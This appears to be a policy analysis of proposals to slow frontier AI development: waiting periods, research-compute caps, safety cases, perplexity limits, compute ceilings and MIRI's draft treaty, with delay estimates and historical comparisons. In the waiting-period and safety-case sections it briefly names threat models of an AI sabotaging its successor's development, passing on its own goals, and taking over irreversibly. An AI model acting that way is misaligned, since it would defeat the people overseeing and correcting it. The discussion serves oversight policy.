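The opponents' main argument is competition with China. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*, an opinion piece in a student journal, argues that fifty sets of state rules would hand China the lead in the century's most important technology. Amodei shares part of this concern and says authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The argument is stronger against a long slowdown than a short one, because Chinese models are roughly six to nine months behind. The United States could give up a few months and stay ahead, but not several years unless China slowed down as well.

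The same article warns that rules could ruin the enormous investments that banks and pension funds have made in AI, and so endanger the wider economy. This concern is stronger after the November sell-off, because politicians may not want to be blamed for a deeper one. Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to SB 53 mainly because it encouraged states, rather than Congress, to lead.

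Others suspect that the companies asking for regulation want it for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. In November, signatories of a public statement accused Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", as quoted by Hashim and colleagues. They ranged from Nate Soares, who wants to stop superintelligence altogether, to the pseudonymous Beff Jezos, who wants AI to go faster, so they are unlikely to agree on a replacement bill. The charge fits the FRONTIER Act poorly. The act's heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so they would fall on the incumbents and spare their smaller competitors.

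Antitrust law weakens the main alternative to regulation, an agreement among the companies. In his September essay, Amodei asked the industry to deliberately slow capability development until safety research catches up, according to Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026). Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could fall under it even if the motive is safety. In a loose precedent, the Justice Department sued the largest US carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. Sharing safety research carries less risk than agreeing on release dates or compute. The antitrust risk is also an argument for a statute. Congress could exempt safety agreements, or it could impose the limit itself, in which case the companies would need no agreement.

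### Four technologies that slowed down

Nuclear power, supersonic airliners, genetically modified (GM) crops and human cloning all spread far less than their supporters expected, and governments restricted all four. The table gives rough judgements of what share of each slowdown came from those restrictions.

| Technology | Main restriction | Share due to rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in the United States | Licensing and safety rules from the 1970s | About a third |
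| Supersonic airliners | US ban on overland flights, 1973 | About a quarter |
| GM crops in Europe | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004, later national bans | About nine tenths |
| Human reproductive cloning | Bans in dozens of countries from the late 1990s | About half |

**Nuclear power.** US utilities cancelled nearly half of the roughly 250 reactors they ordered, including every one ordered between 1974 and 1978. They had lost interest well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in electricity demand fell to less than half its earlier rate of about 7% a year, and high interest rates made long projects ruinously expensive. Safety rules also added to the cost of each plant, but *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to factors outside the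 reactor hardware, such as labour supervision. Regulation caused some of those costs too, so its share of the rise is uncertain.

France built more than 50 reactors in the same period, which shows that the technology was not the obstacle. The comparison with AI fails because the demand is different. When reactor costs rose, utilities could get the same electricity more cheaply from coal plants. Companies that want the most capable AI model have no such substitute, and demand for AI has outgrown the supply of chips.

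**Supersonic airliners.** Concorde's economics were bad before the US banned supersonic flights over land. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's rival supersonic airliner in 1971. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, shortly before the US ban took effect, although they knew it was likely. The best evidence of the bad economics comes from places where the ban didn't apply. Airlines could still fly supersonically over the Atlantic, but only 14 Concordes entered service and nobody built a successor. The Soviet Union, which had no such ban, carried passengers on its own supersonic airliner for only seven months.

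High costs may stop AI developers from reaching the next level of capability, but a level they have already reached soon becomes cheap. Concorde's costs couldn't fall in the same way, because physics kept its fuel use per passenger at several times that of a Boeing 747.

**Genetically modified (GM) crops** are the clearest case of rules stopping a technology that worked. More than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton grown in the United States is genetically modified. The EU approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that the delay broke trade rules. A 2015 reform let member states ban cultivation, and more than half did. EU farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Shoppers' distrust also mattered, since supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products, but farmers elsewhere sold the same crops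 without difficulty.

American opinion on AI today resembles European opinion on genetically modified (GM) food in the late 1990s. The European ban that followed shows that public hostility can produce lasting limits even when an industry and a superpower object. But Europe gave up little, because it could still import GM soy to feed its animals. Seed companies could also keep improving their crops for farmers in the Americas. A European ban on advanced AI would likewise leave companies free to keep developing it elsewhere. Slowing the most advanced AI would require the United States to restrict an industry in which it leads the world.

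Governments acted against human reproductive cloning within months of the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The US House twice voted for a federal ban, but the Senate did not, so the United States never passed one. No one has credibly reported a cloned baby there either, so national law can't be the only thing that prevented it. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and in 2018 Chinese scientists transferred 79 embryos to produce two healthy monkeys. Doctors would not take that risk with a child. Law, professional ethics and poor technique might each have been enough to prevent human cloning, so any division of credit among them is arbitrary.

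Governments find it easiest to ban things that nobody influential wants, and AI is among the things influential people want most. Human cloning was different because few people wanted to clone a child, and a country that banned it lost no money or military power.

### How likely is a limit before expert level?

Reactor builders needed a licence, GM seed companies needed approval, and the US aviation regulator already had authority over aircraft noise when it banned supersonic flights over land. In all three cases, officials could slow the technology with existing powers, often by withholding permission. AI developers need no permission to train a model in the United States. They would still need none under the FRONTIER Act, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify each order. This makes a binding limit on AI harder to impose than the GM case suggests, even with similar public anger.

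A reasonable estimate is a 50% to 60% chance that a state or federal law will let officials stop a dangerous frontier model by March 2028. A kill switch has bipartisan support, and California could act alone. There is perhaps a 15% chance that a rule slowing capability growth at most of the leading developers will be in force by then. Either California would have to pass a cap quickly, set it low enough to constrain developers and defend it in court, or a shock would have to be large enough to change Trump's position. Both figures are judgements, and another serious incident could raise them within days.

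The answer also depends on which milestone counts as expert level. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 or early 2028, law will probably come too late to delay it much. An AI able to do nearly all white-collar work may take longer. If that AI is still some way off when a new president takes office in January 2029, the chance that a binding limit comes first could be close to even.

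## Which rules on AI companies would delay expert-level systems, and by how much?

How long a law would delay expert-level AI depends on which part of AI research it restricts and how early it starts. As of early December 2026, published estimates range from two weeks to about a year. The shortest is for a brief wait before a new model may help with research, and the longest is for a cap on the compute companies spend making models more capable. Nearly all the estimates come from people at the AI Futures Project, and the larger ones assume the restrictions start in January 2027, before any legislature is likely to act. Other proposals would hold a model back until its safeguards are good enough, but nobody can estimate those delays yet because the thresholds haven't been set.

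### Waiting periods

A waiting period bars a company from using a new model to develop more capable ones until a set time after training ends. The company can sell the model in the meantime, and its researchers can keep working with older models. The rule limits only the quality of the AI help that researchers get, not chips, staff or training runs.

Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. It would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities than earlier ones. He describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, models write code for filtering data, as they have at AI companies for years. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human taking part or understanding the process. He wants a principled line drawn somewhere between the two.

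Anthropic's own trial will last 14 days per model, and the company may lengthen it over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The AI Futures Project ran both versions through its model of AI progress, and Lifland reports these median delays:

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
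|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The later milestone slips further because every new model has to wait, and the lost time adds up. Suppose a new model would make research 1.5 times as fast as the old one does. During a 75-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 75/1.5 = 50 days with the new one, so they lose 25 days. If the new model would triple the pace, they lose 50. No single wait can lose them more days than it lasts, but the total delay grows with each later model. In the AI Futures Project's results, each day of waiting delays a superhuman AI researcher by up to a day and top-expert-dominating AI by nearly two.

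The 60-to-90-day figures assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Developers often improve a model in small steps, and if each step stayed below the threshold, researchers could use it immediately and the delay would shrink. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that completed its wait, instead of with the previous update.

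In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a much longer wait, with only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier allowed to help with AI research. If delays grew in proportion to the wait, this would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by six to nine months and top-expert-dominating AI by about 16 months. The actual delays would probably be shorter, because fewer waits fit into the same period when each is longer.

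The group has other reasons for restricting internal use besides the delay. A model that never works on its successor can't sabotage that work or give the successor its own goals, so the rule postpones when either could happen. The public would also get to use each model before the company used it for research, which reverses the current order and gives outsiders time to find its faults. And the rule has its largest effect if AI speeds up research a great deal. People who doubt that this will happen would expect the rule to change little, so they have less reason to oppose it.

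Auditors checking compliance would have to judge whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this with some practice. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants the law to require could serve as the auditors. The project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them.

### Caps on research compute

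A research-compute cap restricts more of the process. It limits the share of a company's compute that may go to making models more capable, which covers experiments, the AI agents that run them and the training of new models. The most detailed version comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Before anyone can enforce a cap, companies have to show where their compute goes, so most of the proposal concerns measurement:

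- **Logging.** The company records every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used, the person or account responsible, the model involved and whether the output feeds into training.
- **Classification.** It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability research.
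- **Disclosure.** It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks. Larsen and Dean would have it add an estimate of the error and describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability research.
- **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure. The company would at first publish it as part of the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires, and later in a form that carries real legal liability, such as its financial reports.

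Their example shows an imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capability research. The figures don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

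A small part of the customer traffic also becomes training data. With that included, the share that makes models more capable falls from 66% to 20%.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (the period when AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They don't give separate figures for the two milestones. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any of its details.

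A delay of about a year seems plausible. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% would reduce the company's research compute by a factor of 4.4. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, its research compute would return to the old level after about 13 months. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where progress depends entirely on research compute, the cap would eventually delay progress by roughly the same amount.

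Another rough check comes from the forum post *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, which estimates that takeoff would be about six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Takeoff here means the stretch of fast progress once AI does the research. If the relationship is a smooth power law, 4.4 times less compute would make takeoff 4.4^0.78, or about 3.2, times slower. A six-month takeoff would then last 19 months. A longer takeoff would be delayed more, so the estimate of a year could be too low if takeoff is gradual.

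The main weakness of a percentage cap is that it loosens as the company grows. After the first 13 months, research compute is above its old level and rising as fast as before. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, a regulator would have to cut the cap from 15% to 3.75% after one year and to about 0.9% after two to hold research compute constant. The company can also buy more chips with the money it earns from the compute that moves to customers. To avoid this loosening, *How should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, another forum post, proposes a hard cap on total research compute, with a progressive tax below it and a training-compute ceiling as a backstop.

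Companies could also misreport their compute use, though Larsen and Dean think additional auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

The AI Futures Project's August plan instead sets minimum shares of compute for uses other than capability research. At least 70% would serve outside customers and 25% would go to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause. Because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the plan requires companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used that share for capability research would therefore pay for work that benefits its competitors. The group says Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, inspired this part of the plan.

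A fixed cap slows AI mostly early on, while models are still fairly weak. A waiting period has little effect then and more effect later, when the newest model would have contributed a lot. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come late, because the risks are greater then and the models themselves can help with safety research. However, the cap looks much more effective at postponing a superhuman AI researcher.

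The group thinks the United States could delay expert-level systems by at most about a year on its own without losing its lead. It estimates that if American developers stopped, Chinese developers would take about a year to catch up. That is longer than the current American lead, because Chinese companies would have no newer American models or methods to copy.

### How the model produces its delays

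The AI Futures model simulates the feedback between AI capability and AI research. In simplified form, a company's human researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments determine how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Efficiency and training compute give effective compute, which determines how capable the next AI is. A more capable AI adds more research labour, and the cycle repeats until the AI reaches a milestone. To estimate a rule's effect, the modellers run the simulation with and without it and compare the dates at which the AI reaches the milestone. A waiting period replaces the newest AI's labour with an older AI's, while a cap reduces experiments, AI labour and training together.

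The estimated delay depends heavily on how much AI labour contributes to progress. Whitfill and colleagues leave labour out, so a waiting period would have no effect in their model. If labour matters a lot and AI provides most of it, each long waiting period could delay progress by almost its full length.

Current evidence lies between these cases. METR's central figures for Anthropic imply that AI makes research there about 1.6 times as fast. If a rule took away all AI help for 75 days, which is harsher than any waiting period, the company would lose 75 × (1 − 1/1.6), or about 28 days. An actual waiting period would cause a shorter delay, since researchers would keep their older models. The estimated delay of two months or more therefore depends on AI contributing far more to research in 2027 and 2028 than it does today. The AI Futures Project expects this, but if Naam is right that the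 feedback is weak, the delays will be much shorter.

The start date matters almost as much. A California law passed without a two-thirds majority would take effect in January 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived that spring, a waiting period would have been in force for only a few months and would delay that milestone by days or weeks. The rule could still slow the later steps towards top-expert-dominating AI. The estimates also assume that companies comply and that the rule doesn't change how much they invest.

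None of these delays would necessarily amount to a sharp slowdown, which requires the pace to fall by at least half. If a milestone is T months away and a rule delays it by D months, the average pace until then falls by D/(T + D). The table applies this formula to a superhuman AI researcher. It treats each delay as fixed and assumes that Larsen and Dean's one-year delay applies to this milestone.

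| Rule | Milestone 1 year away | 2 years away | 3 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 4% slower | 2% | 1% |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 14% slower | 8% | 5% |
| 15% research-compute cap | 50% slower | 33% | 25% |

Only the cap meets the threshold, and only if expert-level systems were no more than a year away. To slow AI sharply for several years, a government would have to keep tightening the cap or combine it with other rules.

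The modellers themselves favour a slowdown. Lifland writes that it would be best to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If those talks failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as the US could manage without losing to China. He calls 60 to 90 days a good first step, but too short to slow self-improvement by nearly as much as the group wants.

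People with these views might exaggerate how well a cap works, since it is their own proposal. Bias in favour of regulation is a less likely explanation for their low figures for waiting periods, although those figures strengthen the case for stricter rules. Larsen and Dean also say that the year of delay from their cap would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a more durable system. Researchers who oppose a slowdown could test all these figures by running their own assumptions through a similar model.

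### Blocking models until safeguards catch up

Amodei's fifth principle ties the pace of AI development to progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities exceeded certain limits without matching improvements in safety and security. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. Authorities could also block models that a company uses only internally. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

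Anthropic has shared a draft bill with a few congressional offices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would ask a federal court to block a dangerous model with insufficient safeguards, and an independent evaluator's assessment would have to support the request. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying the company was still working out whether and how some of the ideas in Amodei's pacing essay could become legislation.

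Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar for OpenAI. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and to raise that limit as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each capability threshold. The test for the first threshold would be monitorability, or whether people can still follow what a model is doing.

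The main difference is that OpenAI relies on standards agreed among AI companies, while Amodei wants the rules set by law, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. A government could still adopt OpenAI's thresholds as binding rules, but it would have to supply the details. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

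Such a rule delays a company only if the required safeguards take longer to develop than the capabilities. Suppose a company would reach the threshold in 12 months. If the safeguards are ready in 10 months, the rule causes no delay. If they take 30 months, the delay is 18 months, and if nobody ever develops them, it is permanent. The rule therefore appeals to people who want to slow down only when there is a reason. However, a single detail, such as the definition of adequate monitoring, could determine whether the rule has little effect or amounts to a ban.

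Zvi doubts that the tests would constrain companies. The major companies already test their models before release, and he doesn't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. For the rule to have any effect, a failed test would have to stop the model automatically or at least put the burden of proof on the company.

### The case against pacing by safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate under stated conditions. Amodei's fifth principle would in practice require something like one. In August, the AI Futures Project thought a good version of this approach was the best form of regulation. In that version, several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk from a company's planned work, and the government would average their estimates and hold the company to a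 limit.

Such a system would reward companies for making AI safer. For example, a company could be allowed to move faster if it chose a safer but less efficient design or withdrew a misbehaving model from its research, neither of which a compute cap rewards.

The group's worked example shows how hard it would be to set the limit. It assumes that a takeoff at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three leading companies, that allows each a risk of roughly 1% a month. The combined risk after 17 months would be

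1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 40%

The numbers are only illustrative. Using them would require assessors to tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one, for an event that has never happened.

The group listed several other problems. Companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and few institutions could withstand that pressure for long. A hostile government could use subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute rule would treat all companies alike. A limit on near-term risk might do little to encourage long-term safety research. It would also not account for the chance that a rival steals or copies a model that was safe while only its developer had it.

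By December the group had decided against the approach for now. Lifland writes that the group disagrees with Amodei about how promising compute caps are compared with blocking models that lack matching safeguards. He still wants governments to have the power to block a dangerous model. He says these decisions would be contested, but that this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

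The objection that safety cases depend on judgment is strong. METR and Anthropic already disagree about whether Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, so a regulator would find it hard to defend in court a decision based on such an assessment. But a compute cap also requires judgment. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capability research crisply and that many cases are borderline. Errors matter less under a cap, because misjudging one project changes the compute total by a fraction of a percent, while an error in a safety case can let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one.

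### Perplexity as a measure of pace

Any rule with a capability threshold needs a way to measure capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. If L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

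perplexity = e^L

A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it had two equally likely tokens to choose from. OpenAI reports the log-perplexity, L, on its internal code.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What the model could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Reason usefully step by step |
| A more recent OpenAI model | about 0.76 | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
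| Expected future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a concrete standard. One possible standard is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

A limit in the expected range could soon start to constrain developers. With the small scaling exponents that Succi and colleagues cite, 0.05 to 0.10, lowering L from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about 2.3 to 5.2 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, developers would need about four to seven months. They would need longer if L is already close to the lowest value any model could reach, but nobody knows whether it is. Once the limit took effect, the length of the delay would depend entirely on how soon better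 monitoring arrived.

Better algorithms make a limit on training compute less effective every year. A perplexity limit would still catch the stronger models these algorithms produce, because better algorithms also lower perplexity. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a similar point from a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus and was speaking in a personal capacity.

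However, perplexity measures only the progress made in pretraining. Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although nearly three years of rapid progress separate them. A perplexity limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress, which came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

Companies' scores are also hard to compare because developers use different test data and split text into tokens differently, and outsiders can't check a score on OpenAI's private code. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and hopes that more openness will lead to comparable measurements. A regulator would need to score every company's models itself on a secret set of test documents, and would still have to combine perplexity with tests of the finished models.

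### If-then rules

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is more cautious about slowing AI down. It notes that delay could postpone medical cures and economic growth, and that evidence on the dangers of automated AI research is still limited. It therefore suggests that the government decide in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or doing research that makes further automation safer.

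This scheme resembles Larsen and Dean's reallocation of compute, except that it takes effect only once a company crosses a threshold. IFP says that AI might still improve much faster under it than it does today. The scheme could therefore cause a large delay relative to an unregulated takeoff but none relative to today's trend. That may be enough for people worried about a sudden jump in capabilities, but it would not keep AI below expert level if ordinary progress would have reached that level anyway.

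IFP hasn't set the thresholds, and most of its 23 recommendations are about preparation. It wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. It also wants the government and industry to develop ways to verify how companies use their chips, and to build a data centre where outsiders can check everything that runs. A cap on research compute would need much of the same set of institutions and tools, so these steps would shorten the time between deciding to slow AI and having a rule that works.

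The table compares the proposals. Where it gives two delays, they are for a superhuman AI researcher and then for top-expert-dominating AI.

| Rule | What it restricts | Estimated delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait (Anthropic's trial) | Use of the newest model in research | 2 weeks; 4 weeks | Voluntary and short |
| 60-to-90-day wait (Amodei) | Use of the newest model in research | 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months | May not cover small updates |
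| 15% research-compute cap (Larsen and Dean) | Experiments, AI research labour and training | About a year, not split by milestone | Loosens as total compute grows |
| Safeguards before each capability threshold (Amodei; Altman and Brockman) | Training or use of models that lack safeguards | From none to indefinite | Depends on contested judgments of risk |
| Perplexity limit (Pachocki) | Gains from pretraining | Depends on the limit and on progress in monitoring | Misses gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning |
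| If-then reallocation (IFP) | Automated research above a risk threshold | None until a company crosses the threshold | Thresholds not yet set |

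## What would it take to keep systems below expert level?

The pacing rules with published estimates would delay expert-level AI by weeks or, at most, about a year. Keeping AI below that level indefinitely is much harder, because developers who can't use more compute can still find better algorithms, improve existing models or move their work abroad. A government that wanted to prevent expert-level AI would have to block all these routes, and it would need China to do the same. As of early December 2026, no government has tried this, and the closest rules in force are US controls on who may buy or rent advanced chips.

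### Why a fixed ceiling leaks

A training-compute ceiling limits the compute a developer may use to train one model. It looks like the simplest way to prevent expert-level AI, because compute is easy to count and the rule applies before anyone knows what the model can do. But capability depends on effective compute, which also grows when algorithms improve. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a ceiling that starts at C has to fall to

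C(t) = C / g^t

after t years to hold effective compute constant.

Suppose the ceiling starts at 10^26 FLOP, the training compute threshold in California's SB 53. If efficiency triples every year, the ceiling has to fall to 10^26/9, or 1.1 × 10^25, within two years. That is about half of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the ceiling has to fall to 10^26/36, or 2.8 × 10^24, in the same two years.

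| Efficiency gain per year | Ceiling at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A regulator wouldn't know which row to follow, because estimates of the yearly gain range from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If it assumed a threefold gain and the true gain was sixfold, effective compute would still double every year.

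If the ceiling on training compute stayed at 10^26 operations, developers would soon pass any capability level it was meant to enforce, because training would become more efficient. Grok 4 took about five times that much compute. If efficiency tripled each year, a developer could match Grok 4 within the ceiling after about a year and a half. If it grew sixfold each year, this would take about 11 months.

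A fixed ceiling on training compute would still slow progress. If compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year, freezing compute cuts the growth of effective compute, measured in powers of ten, by 59%. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, the cut is 47%. A fixed ceiling could therefore cause a sharp slowdown, or come close to one, without keeping AI below any particular level.

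### Gains after pretraining and at run time

These figures assume that the ceiling covers everything that makes a model better. A ceiling on pretraining alone would miss most of the computing that leading companies now do. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Pretraining's share of their compute is projected to fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share for later training, such as reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%.

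A regulator could close this gap by counting all training, whatever the method. It would also have to add up successive runs on the same model, or a developer could split one long run into several short ones.

Gains at run time are harder to limit. A model can give much better answers when it reasons for longer, as in the OpenAI graphs that Ord examined, but this involves no training because its parameters don't change. A company can also run many copies of a model at once or give it better tools. A limit on these uses would affect every customer who gives a model a hard problem, so it would be much less popular than a limit on training.

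### How much compute new algorithms need

A limit on compute would weaken more slowly if researchers needed large amounts of compute to find better algorithms. To test whether they do, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train all the models for the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also calculated the speed of the hardware from the number and type of chips.

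The amounts of computation are small. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. They trained on one machine with eight chips, which were together less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no computation. Most of these nine are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so their inventors had to run them briefly on many chips, but without training a whole model.

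The table counts how many innovations on Barnett's list fit under various caps. The list gives hardware speeds for only 23 of them.

| Cap | Innovations that fit |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 of 36 |
| 8 H100s | 13 of 23 |
| 16 H100s | 15 of 23 |
| 128 H100s | 20 of 23 |

Barnett points out that even a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped any of them, because the most compute-intensive took less than 4 × 10^23 FLOP. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

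The true compute use was higher, because papers rarely report failed experiments and often leave large-scale tests to others. But researchers with little compute would use it more carefully. The study also covers only pretraining methods that companies have published.

A more important limitation is that Barnett asks whether each successful innovation would fit under a cap, not how many innovations researchers could find in a year. A cap on a company's total research compute, like the one Larsen and Dean propose, would reduce the number of ideas it could try, including the many that fail. His evidence is therefore strong against caps on single training runs but weaker against caps on total research compute.

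Caps may also become more effective. Some innovations have needed a significant amount of computation, and that amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s in 2028, and caps at those levels might slow research. Such caps would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Barnett recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal limits on research.

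### MIRI's draft agreement

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers want to halt work towards superintelligence. In November 2025, he and three colleagues published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty combines limits on compute with limits on research, under a coalition led by the United States and China. It is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, so it would also block a superhuman AI researcher.

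**Training.** The draft sets different rules for training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

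The upper limit on training compute is about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, and companies could keep running those. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They set the compute limit low because better algorithms could produce more capable models with the same compute.

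Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Countries would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Private owners could keep their chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally not sell them to countries outside the agreement.

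The 16-chip limit on unregistered clusters is consistent with the training limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore break the lower limit, but would find it impractical to break the upper one.

The draft restricts research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on more efficient AI chips, and on methods for training across many scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

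The research limits largely determine how long the agreement could last. If efficiency kept tripling every year, after ten years a developer could match a current 10^24 FLOP model with 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could supply in about five hours. If the limits reduced the gain to 1.2-fold a year, the developer would still need 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about four months on 16 H100s. The 1.2 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how well a research ban would work. Sudden jumps in efficiency are another danger. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about 7-fold.

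Chip controls can't enforce these research limits. On Barnett's list, about two thirds of the innovations with known hardware needed no more than 16 H100s, so researchers could have developed them on clusters that the agreement leaves unregistered. The coalition would also have to keep track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations.

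**Verification and enforcement.** The US and China would each check compliance for themselves, because neither would trust the other's word. They would rely on inspectors, cameras, records of what chips are doing, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who could get asylum. The draft borrows from nuclear inspections, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. Members would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a country that broke the rules or didn't join, and could go as far as disrupting its AI projects.

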